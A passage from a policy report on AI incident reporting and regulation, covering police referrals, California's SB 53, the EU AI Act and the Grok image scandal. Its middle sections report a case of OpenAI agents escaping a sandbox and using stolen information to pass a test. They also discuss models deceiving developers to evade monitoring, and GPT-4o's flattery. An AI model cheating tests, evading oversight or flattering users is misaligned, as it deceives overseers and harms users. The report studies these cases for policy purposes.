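| Other users reported for each attacker | 20 | 125 |

The looser rule finds 11 more attackers but reports about 1,900 more people who would never have attacked anyone, or roughly 173 for each additional attacker. The ratio is high because attackers are very rare, even among users flagged by the screening. Better reviewers would lower the ratio, but not to zero.

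Whether that is acceptable depends on what the police do next. If 173 people have a short conversation with a trained officer and one murder is prevented, most people would probably accept that. They might not if many of the 173 face an armed arrest, a night in jail or a criminal record. The company chooses the threshold but has little control over the police response, which may vary greatly between a Canadian town and a Brazilian state.

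People may also stop seeking help. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might tell a chatbot before telling a doctor, and OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm such users and direct them to support. After reading about the Florida arrest, some may keep quiet or switch to an open model on their own computer, where nobody else would see the warning signs. It is hard to know how many would, but people planning violence would have the most reason to do so.

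The civil liberties objection would remain even if every report were accurate. When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic normally requires valid legal process, except in emergencies that threaten imminent death or injury. In a referral, the company's software scans conversations without any particular suspicion or any need for a judge's approval, and the company then reports a suspect to the police. The company in effect acts as a police informant on users who came to it for help with homework or a marriage.

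OpenAI also decides how much the police see. According to Rijo, the Brazilian farmer's lawyer complains that the company handed over only what his client typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies can matter a lot, because what looks like a real threat on its own may be a line in a story that the chatbot helped to write. A company operating worldwide also has to decide which police forces it can trust, because in some countries the police treat criticism of the government as a threat.

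Users can't easily find out what the threshold is for telling the police. Anthropic's privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that it is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. The emergency exception in its policy on government requests is narrower because it requires the harm to be imminent.

These objections justify keeping referrals rare, and so far referrals seem to be rare. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 200 referrals in a quarter amount to one for every 4 million users. The objections are weaker as a defence of the decision in June 2025. By then OpenAI had read the user's chats and judged them serious enough for a ban, so most of the loss of privacy had already happened. The police can also check things that a chatbot company can't, such as whether someone owns guns or has threatened people before.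 A company can therefore ask them to look into a case without being sure that the user is dangerous, provided it makes its doubts clear and sends the whole conversation.

OpenAI is also adding responses that don't involve the police. Since July 2026 it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes their teenager's account over violence. In April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted person for OpenAI to notify when they may need support. According to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone fixates on hurting others, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending a chat is much less intrusive than a police visit, but like a ban, it may lead the user to go elsewhere before the clearest warning appears.

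## Incident reporting laws and the example of drug safety

OpenAI decided for itself whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker, but developers must now report some kinds of incident by law. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents to the state. Legislators drew up the list of incidents, and it has the same weakness as a company's watchlist, because developers can lawfully keep quiet about any incident that isn't on it.

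### What California requires

According to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a "critical safety incident" is any of four events:

1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
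4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which leaves out much military use regardless of the number of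 deaths.

A developer must report an incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

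Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal for reports from both developers and the public. The office must review developers' reports, but it does not have to review those from the public. All the reports are exempt from California's public records law.

An earlier draft of the law was broader. An amendment listed in a California Assembly bill analysis narrowed some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

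State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* also requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. These definitions determine which models and companies the law covers. Nobody has a duty to review the definition of a critical safety incident, so the law can keep up with larger models more easily than with new kinds of harm.

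### New York's version and the missing figures

New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. The governor approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

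New York's RAISE Act will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the laws of California, New York and Illinois and found that all three define a critical safety incident identically. Developers will therefore have to report incidents sooner in New York than in California, but they won't have to report more kinds of incidents.

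No state seems to have published any figures by early December 2026. California's emergency office must send the legislature an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date. If the summary lists no incidents, readers won't be able to tell whether the year was safe or the definition of an incident was too narrow.

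### Three events under the California definition

OpenAI would not have had to report the GPT-4o update of April 2025 even if the law had been in force then. Flattery is not one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk. Even if the update had contributed to 60 deaths, they would have come from separate conversations, and the definition covers only harm "arising from a single incident". The update might have been reportable only as a "loss of control", a category that requires just one death or injury. The law doesn't define the phrase, but it would be hard to apply to a model that OpenAI withdrew within a week. It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was a frontier model, because the threshold is 10^26 computing operations in training and OpenAI has not published its figure.

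The Tumbler Ridge shooting would not qualify either. It killed or injured fewer than 50 people, and even a higher toll would not have counted, because a person carried out the attack with a gun and the model did none of the three things in the definition. The 24-hour rule on imminent danger to life would not have applied, because it covers only danger posed by a "critical safety incident", and a violent user is not an incident under the law. Even if OpenAI's staff had been certain that the user was about to attack, SB 53 would not have required them to tell anyone.

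The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest of the three to classify. Around 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A senior official from California's emergency office told a hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

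Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out the first three categories. The fourth has several conditions, and Arnold and Llerena went through them in July:

- **"Deceptive techniques":** this is arguable. The agents used stolen information to pass a test, but they may simply have tried everything that worked. OpenAI's later account makes deception harder to establish, because the agents discussed their plans quite openly in their chain of thought.
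- **"Outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior":** the agents probably meet this condition, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI.
- **"Materially increased catastrophic risk":** this is the most difficult condition to meet. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the three kinds of conduct, but a theft of test answers is a long way from 50 deaths.

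KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* interprets the second condition differently, reporting that the law expressly excludes the sort of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the law's wording better, since "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. Under either reading, OpenAI would have had a duty to report only if it also met the other two conditions.

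Arnold and Llerena's strongest criticism is that a developer needs a lot of information to apply this test. To know whether it must report, it has to know whether its model was being deceptive and how much the risk has grown, which are the things the state wants to learn from the reports.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in voluntarily and in August asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November the state's Government Operations Agency recommended wider incident reporting, independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These are only recommendations, so the definition that excluded the break-in still stands.

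### The case for a short mandatory list

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adverse event reporting system for AI, which would collect reports of harm from products already in use. The four Stanford University researchers advise against starting by making developers report much more. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security, and compared the design of 11 such systems.

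Under the proposal, developers would have to report a few severe and narrowly defined events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. Everyone else, including users and companies that build on the models, could voluntarily report anything less severe. The government would regularly review the mandatory list and extend it as it learned more.

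Gailmard and colleagues give two reasons to keep the mandatory list short. First, a vague or broad duty produces many low-quality reports, so the agency struggles to pick out the serious ones. Banks' "defensive" reports about their customers show that this can happen. Second, a broad duty makes companies reluctant to report, because each report could lead to a lawsuit, an investigation or bad publicity, and they may comply as superficially as they can.

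The researchers would therefore protect companies that report promptly and honestly, unless they had been wilfully negligent. American aviation has a similar system for near misses. Pilots can report them to NASA, which removes the pilots' names, and those who report get some protection from civil liability and from penalties such as losing their licence.

The first reason is much weaker for developers than for the public. SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies, and each report needs little more than a paragraph. If ten developers each sent two reports a week, the state would receive about 1,000 a year, which a small team could read. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that a law with such light requirements can cover more kinds of harm. They would have developers report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a failure of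 safety or security. The word "unexpected" is valuable because it covers events that no legislator thought of.

The second reason is harder to answer. A short list of definite events is easier to enforce, because a company that fears a lawsuit can interpret "unexpected" as narrowly as it likes, and an outsider would struggle to prove it wrong.

### Who would report a harm that nobody named

Under Gailmard and colleagues' proposal, detecting unlisted harms would depend mainly on voluntary reports. Such reports would probably have worked well for detecting GPT-4o's flattery, and a public agency could have received thousands of them over the first weekend.

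Less obvious harms are harder to report. The tenant who was given the wrong eviction deadline might learn of the mistake in court and report it, if she remembered where she got the date. The woman whose gym timetable a stalker discussed with a chatbot doesn't know that a chatbot was involved. Only the developer could report her case, and it won't unless its own systems or staff have noticed the problem.

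Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database. Someone has to detect it, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The people who run the database then have to find the report and judge that it fits the database's scope. If half of the remaining cases passed each filter, only 1 in 64 would reach the database, and those cases would not be representative of the rest.

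California's public portal is narrower than the voluntary part of the Stanford proposal. People can use it to report critical safety incidents, defined the same way as for developers, so the tenant's case would not belong there.

### How drug regulators look for side effects

Drug regulators have worked on this problem for much longer. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it made drug companies report adverse reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators now combine three methods that require different amounts of advance knowledge.

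**Monitoring for named outcomes.** Before a vaccine comes into use, researchers list conditions it might cause. They count cases in the medical records of vaccinated people and compare the total with the number they would expect without the vaccine. If they expect 4 cases of a condition, chance alone would produce 12 or more only about once in 1,000 times. In the US, the Vaccine Safety Datalink repeats these comparisons as new records arrive, using stricter thresholds to allow for the repeated testing. This is the most reliable of the methods, but it works only for conditions on the list.

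Doctors, patients and manufacturers can report any suspected reaction to a drug, including one nobody anticipated. Gailmard and colleagues point out that this lets the FDA monitor for risks without specifying them in advance. Analysts often don't know how many people took a drug, so they compare its reports with those for other drugs. Suppose a drug has 1,000 reports, 20 of which involve liver failure, while all other drugs together have a million reports, 2,000 of which do. Liver failure makes up 2% of the reports for this drug and 0.2% for the others. This tenfold difference is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the drug caused the liver failures, because a news story can prompt many people to report the same symptom.

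A statistical search can check every diagnosis in the medical records for an unusual number of cases soon after treatment. One version arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups such as heart disease down to specific conditions, and tests every branch. The main difficulty is false alarms. If a search tests 5,000 diagnoses and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, a harmless vaccine would set off about five. Researchers therefore shuffle the dates at random many times, measure how strong the strongest false signal usually is, and investigate only signals in the real data that are stronger.

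Open reports can reveal rare problems that a random sample would probably miss, as happened with the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine. On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing its use after six reports of a rare disorder among more than 6.8 million doses. The patients, all women aged 18 to 48, had clots in the veins that drain the brain and low counts of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. When the agencies lifted the pause ten days later, they had confirmed 15 cases in about 8 million doses, or roughly two per million. A random sample of 3,000 vaccinated people would have had about a 0.6% chance of including one of these cases.

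A count of all blood clots could easily have missed the disorder. If one person in 1,000 has a clot each year, 6.8 million people will have about 260 clots in any two weeks, and six more would not stand out. Doctors noticed the combination of clots and low platelets, which is unusual because a low platelet count normally causes bleeding.

American doctors had some idea what to look for, however, because European doctors and regulators had linked a similar disorder to AstraZeneca's vaccine a few weeks earlier. The reports were also not entirely voluntary, because during emergency use vaccine providers had to report serious adverse events even if they doubted that the vaccine was the cause.

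That duty depends on how badly the patient is hurt, not on how the harm came about, so a short list of severe outcomes can cover causes that nobody has thought of. California's SB 53 also lists severe outcomes, but it usually adds conditions about what the model must have done.

Outside researchers have also found side effects that clinical trials and routine reports missed. RADAR, a partnership academics set up in 1998, investigated individual cases and identified such reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners. According to Gailmard and colleagues, it found them faster than the FDA did alone and led to changes in drug labels.

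### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These methods rely on standard diagnoses. Hospitals across a country record the same illness under the same code, so a computer can add up cases from all of them. AI harms have no such codes. One person might describe a chatbot's answer as flattering, while others describe the same answer as manipulative or supportive.

Regulators also knew how many people had received the Janssen vaccine, so they could calculate a rate from the six reports. If complaints about a chatbot's medical advice double in a year, the advice may have become worse, or twice as many people may have asked for it. Developers have the usage figures needed to tell which, but they publish few of them. Gailmard and colleagues list the lack of usage data first among the problems their proposal leaves unsolved.

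The most serious difference may be that chatbots usually have no equivalent of the doctor, who has examined many patients, can recognise an unusual case and didn't make the drug. The user may not see the harm, and the developer has reasons not to report it. Teachers, therapists and lawyers see some of the consequences, but they may never learn that AI was involved.

AI products also change faster. A vaccine stays much the same for months, while the flattering version of GPT-4o lasted only a few days. A model might no longer exist by the time an agency had enough reports to calculate anything.

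AI developers have a large advantage over drug companies because they often have a transcript of what happened, while a drug company can't see inside its customers' bodies. Once somebody reports a wrong eviction deadline, a developer could search its stored conversations for the same mistake and count how often it occurred. Even one good report could be very useful if it reached the developer before the records expired.

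### What public incident databases collect

Without an official system, researchers rely on two main public databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe how each one works.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Contents in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Source | Submissions from volunteers, mostly news articles | Articles from a news service |
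| Who sorts them | Human editors | Language models |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm that implicates an AI system | Harm from AI, or an event that could plausibly lead to it |
| Main weakness | Depends on what a small group happens to read | Counts some incidents more than once |

The volunteers are a small group. Of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 123 named people supplied 4,932, or 84%. Most of them send in articles they come across. The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers reports more widely, but it groups articles only if they were published within four days of each other, so coverage of a lawsuit or an anniversary can make an old case look like a new one.

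Both databases depend mainly on journalists, so a chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral is very likely to appear in them. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No single borrower can afford to challenge it, no journalist covers it, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone identifying the problem.

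### Counting harmful answers about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also propose a way to draw conclusions from such patchy records. An analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to it, which event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods and compares their growth. A problem is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per exposure falls. "Concentrating" and "receding" cover cases where exposure falls, and a problem with weak data is "unclassifiable".

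Their main example concerns Americans who turn to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They asked in how many conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The databases were little help. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, the researchers were left with one individual case from 2024 and three from 2025.

They learned much more from OpenAI's own figures. They took its estimate of the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to all American chatbot users. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the share of bad answers fell from about 60% in 2024 to about 8% by the end of 2025.

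| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful answer | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

The researchers classified the problem as "mitigating" because each conversation had become safer, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million. When they allowed for uncertainty in the estimates, the probability of "mitigating" was only 59%, with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

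The totals are probably too high. OpenAI's tests concentrated on difficult cases, so the failure rate in ordinary conversations should be lower. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT, although at least Google had not published comparable figures. The downward trend is more believable than the totals, because a constant bias in the tests would affect both years.

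The estimate was possible only because OpenAI had decided to measure this harm and publish the results. The method also requires someone to name the harm first, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that it will not identify new ways for AI to hurt people. Even when a harm is already known, the data are often too poor to classify it. When they tried the method on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they found both unclassifiable.

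## The EU AI Act: lists written into law and how they are amended

A legislature usually needs years to change a list in a statute, while a company can change its own watchlist in an afternoon. The European Union adopted its main law on AI, the AI Act, in June 2024 and first amended it in July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the Act's duties and added two bans on sexual images made with AI. Seven months before the amendment, Grok, a chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, began producing sexualised pictures of real people in very large numbers.

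### What each list requires

The table shows three lists as they stood in early December 2026. Developers can sign the code of practice, which is not part of the Act, to show how they meet the Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

| List | Effect of being on it | Who can add to it | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5): ten | A ban on sale and use | Parliament and Council, by new law | Every year |
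| High-risk uses (Annex III): eight areas | Risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and incident reports | The Commission, within an existing area; otherwise Parliament and Council | Uses every year; areas by August 2028, then every four years |
| Systemic risks (code of practice): four | Assessment before release, safeguards and incident reports | Whoever revises the code, with the EU's AI Office | "Regularly", with no fixed interval |

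Article 5 covers practices such as scoring people on their social behaviour and inferring employees' emotions at work. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for breaching the new bans at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The eight areas of Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Each area lists specific uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring a borrower's credit. The main duties for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market by then stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly, so an old tool for sorting CVs could remain exempt for years.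 Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

A developer can also decide that its system poses no significant risk even though its use is on the list, for instance because the system does only a narrow procedural task. The developer must document that judgement and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

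The Act defines a serious incident much more broadly than California does. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the definition covers any incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A single death is enough, however the model behaved. The developer normally has 15 days to report an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if it has disrupted critical infrastructure or broken EU law across several countries.

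But this duty applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so before then the duty covers almost nothing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents, and the code sets similar deadlines for them, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### A use on none of the lists

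The Act would give little help to the tenant who got the wrong eviction deadline from a chatbot. Annex III covers AI that helps a judge interpret the law, but not a chatbot that advises the public. The chatbot's developer must make clear to her that she is talking to a machine, and must take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI. If the chatbot runs on one of the most capable models, the developer must also look for systemic risks, but a few hundred wrong deadlines would be unlikely to count as one.

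The Act leaves consumer protection and data protection law in place, so she might complain under those laws or sue. But the AI Act would probably not require the developer to count such mistakes or report them to an authority.

The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so none of its lists would cover a system like Maven, however many people it harmed.

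### What the Commission can change by itself

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the use belongs to one of the eight areas and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as great as that of uses already listed. In judging the risk, the Commission must consider 11 factors, including how widely people use the system, whether they can avoid it, whether its effects are reversible and whether it has already caused harm.

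Annex III lists the pricing of life and health insurance under essential services, but not the pricing of home insurance. If, for example, the Commission found that AI pricing was keeping people in poor districts from getting home insurance, and judged the risk to be as serious as that of the uses already listed, it could add home insurance pricing. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, would then have three months to block the change, or six if either asked for more time.

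Companion chatbots are harder to add to the list, because emotional dependence doesn't fit any of the eight areas. The Commission would have to propose a ninth area, and Parliament and the Council would have to pass it as a new law. Adding anything to Article 5 requires the same process.

The Commission considers past harm when deciding whether to add a use to the list, but developers of systems such as insurance tools have to report serious incidents only if the use is already listed. For all other uses, the Commission depends on complaints, researchers and journalists, so it has the least evidence about the uses it might need to add.

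The Act requires the Commission to assess every year whether Annex III or Article 5 needs changing, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. The first two assessments were due around August 2025 and August 2026, and a consultation in summer 2025 asked for views on both lists. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to assess whether Annex III needs new areas. A broader evaluation of the Act is due a year later.

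If the Omnibus was the first amendment to the Act, the Commission added no uses to Annex III in the first two years. The Omnibus did not change the annex either. This may be reasonable, since the duties attached to the annex have not begun and there is little experience to learn from. But it means nobody has yet tried the Act's quickest way of updating a list.

### Four named risks and a search for others

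The code of practice combines a fixed list of risks with a duty to search for others. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires developers who sign it to assess four risks for every model it covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This requirement guarantees minimum coverage but does not address the quality of the tests, and popular public benchmarks contain few questions about the capabilities central to these risks.

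The developer must also list other risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must use outside research, its experience with similar models, reports of incidents and near misses, and any relevant warnings from the AI Office. It then analyses each risk and decides which are systemic. The chapter gives examples to consider, including harm to mental health, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

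According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must complete the whole process before major decisions such as a release or a significant update. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. A thorough search before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 might have identified flattery as a risk, provided OpenAI regarded the update as significant.

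This is a big improvement on developers' own frameworks, none of which had a real process for finding new kinds of risk when Stelling and colleagues scored them. However, a developer can search conscientiously and still discard much of what it finds, because under the Act a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could fairly object that far older software can also put a woman's face on a naked body, and conclude that the risk is not systemic. OpenAI's "net new" criterion has much the same effect.

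It is also hard to tell whether a developer has searched well for additional risks, especially if it lists none. Ziosi and colleagues found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The AI Office therefore has no established standard for judging a search.

The AI Office receives a report from each developer describing how it searched for risks and what it found. The office could compare the reports for similar models and ask why one developer had left out a risk that four others had found. It could also ask which risks each developer discarded and why. When a new harm emerged, officials could check whether complaints about it had been available before the model's release. Outsiders can do little of this, because the code of practice requires developers to publish only summaries, and only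 when those are needed to deal with the risks.

As another check, the code requires developers to use independent testers unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified tester is available. But the code is much more detailed about testing a model for known dangers than about judging whether the developer thought of the right ones.

### How Grok came to undress strangers

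In late 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people when given prompts such as "put her in a bikini". The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Musk joined in at first, reposting bikini pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates. SW Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* reports that the image feature launched on 29 December. People could make a request in a public reply to a stranger's photograph, and Grok would post the result in the same thread.

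X restricted the feature to paying users on 8 and 9 January, after it had run for about ten days. It added restrictions on 14 January, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

The best-known estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced between 29 December and 9 January. It used AI to help analyse the sample and classed 12,995 images (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That rate implies just over 3 million sexualised images in the full set. The Decoder also cites a *New York Times* estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised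 images of women in nine days.

With a sample of 20,000, the larger estimate has a 95% margin of error of only about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The group's estimate of 23,338 images of children is less certain because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes about people's ages could add to the uncertainty.

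The margin of error matters less than what the group counted. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the group did not examine the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some of the images may show the people who made them, and others may show people who never existed. The AI-written summary in the OECD's public database entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual. Even if only one in ten showed a real person who had not consented, that would be 300,000 such images in under two weeks.

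The problem was also easy to find. If 65% of the images were sexualised, an employee who looked at 20 at random would have seen about 13 sexualised images. The images were on a public website, so privacy was no obstacle, and Musk had reposted some of them. xAI, the company that makes Grok, therefore did not need a better classifier to learn what was happening.

### What xAI's framework covered

xAI's risk framework of August 2025 dealt with malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use it concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure that could kill more than 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An altered photograph of a classmate comes nowhere near that, however badly it affects her.

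The framework was also weak on the risks it did cover. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 22% for identifying risks, above the median, but 5% for dealing with them, the lowest of the 12 companies. They also note that xAI removed specific capability thresholds from the framework between the draft and the final version.

xAI's rules for users, though, already banned pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. The company had named much of the harm but had not built safeguards that stopped its own product from causing it. Adding sexual images to the framework would have helped only if xAI had then tested the feature and delayed its release.

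### Which laws already applied

The AI Act offered little help in January 2026. Article 5 did not mention sexual images, and Annex III does not cover image generators. By signing the code's safety chapter, xAI had agreed to look for additional systemic risks, but the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. It is also unclear whether the model behind the images was capable enough for those duties to apply.

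Criminal law covered some of the images. A 2011 directive already required EU countries to outlaw child sexual abuse material. A 2024 directive requires them to criminalise sharing sexually explicit fakes of real people without consent, but they have until June 2027 to pass the necessary laws. Such laws mainly target people who make or share images, so using them to fix a single faulty product would have meant prosecuting thousands of users one by one, which would have been slow.

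The EU acted fastest under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. X had to do this before introducing any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. On 26 January the Commission opened formal proceedings to examine whether X had done so for Grok. The duty covers illegal content in general, so the Commission could act without a list that named "undressing strangers". Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had begun its own investigation of X under the Online Safety Act a fortnight before the Commission.

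X was already subject to this general duty when the feature launched, but the duty did not prevent the harm. It let officials act within a month instead of waiting for a new law, but people had made most of the images by then.

### From the first images to an amended list

The Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to reduce the burden on companies. The proposal contained no ban on sexual images. Parliament and the Council added one during negotiations, and Parliament approved the result on 16 June, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced.

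| Date | Event | Days after the feature's launch |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | X launches Grok's image feature | 0 |
| 8–9 January 2026 | X limits it to paying users | 10–11 |
| 14 January | X adds further restrictions | 16 |
| 26 January | The Commission opens proceedings under the Digital Services Act | 28 |
| 16 June | Parliament approves the ban | 169 |
| 27 July | The amended AI Act enters into force | 210 |
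| 2 December | The ban begins to apply | 338 |

The law's preamble refers to the "widespread use" of systems that generate intimate images without consent and to the spread of "nudification" apps, but doesn't name Grok. It also mentions the Commission's duty to keep Article 5 under review, but cites no findings from the yearly reviews. Given the timing, the Grok scandal very likely prompted the change. The reviews seem to have played little part.

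Eleven months is fast for EU legislation, since the original Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. The ban moved quickly because a suitable bill was already under negotiation. If the scandal had come a year later, the ban might have had to wait for a new bill.

The change looks much slower when measured from the start of the harm. DeepNude, an app that produced fake nude pictures of women from ordinary photographs, appeared in June 2019. The EU then negotiated and adopted the AI Act without banning such software, and the ban took effect about seven and a half years after the app's release. Women had been complaining about these tools for years, but it took a scandal on one of the world's largest social networks to change the list.

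### What the new ban covers

The European Union banned the sale of systems intended to make intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also banned the sale of a system if such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Developers must also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. Anyone who uses a system to make such material also breaks the Act, unless they are acting in a purely private capacity. Criminal law may still apply to private use.

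The rule on foreseeable results is the one that matters for a product like Grok, which xAI presumably did not design for abuse. A company cannot escape it by describing its product as a general image editor. The rule also requires developers to respond to complaints, so even this closed list contains a small duty to monitor. The preamble makes clear that authorised testing for child abuse material may continue, because testers could otherwise break the law when a safeguard they are checking fails.

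The ban on images of adults covers only realistic depictions of sexually explicit activity or of intimate parts such as genitals, exposed buttocks or female breasts. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. A picture that puts a real woman in an ordinary bikini would therefore usually fall outside the ban, although requests of that kind started the trend. Nobody has published how many of the 3 million images the ban would have covered, but the number must be well below the total.

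There are reasons to draw the line at nudity. The preamble mentions medical imaging and apps for trying on clothes, and a ban on every revealing picture would affect satire and advertising too. A line based on nudity is also much easier to apply than one based on humiliation. But users can learn where the line is and stay just within it.

### Why legislators prefer closed lists

The best argument for a closed list is that people should be able to know in advance what the law forbids. A company that risks a fine of 7% of its turnover needs to check its product against a text before it invests. A ban on "harmful AI" would leave companies unsure what was banned, and careful ones would probably interpret it more cautiously than reckless ones. Legal certainty matters even more when a ban restricts expression, which is why the preamble stresses that the new prohibitions are "closely tailored".

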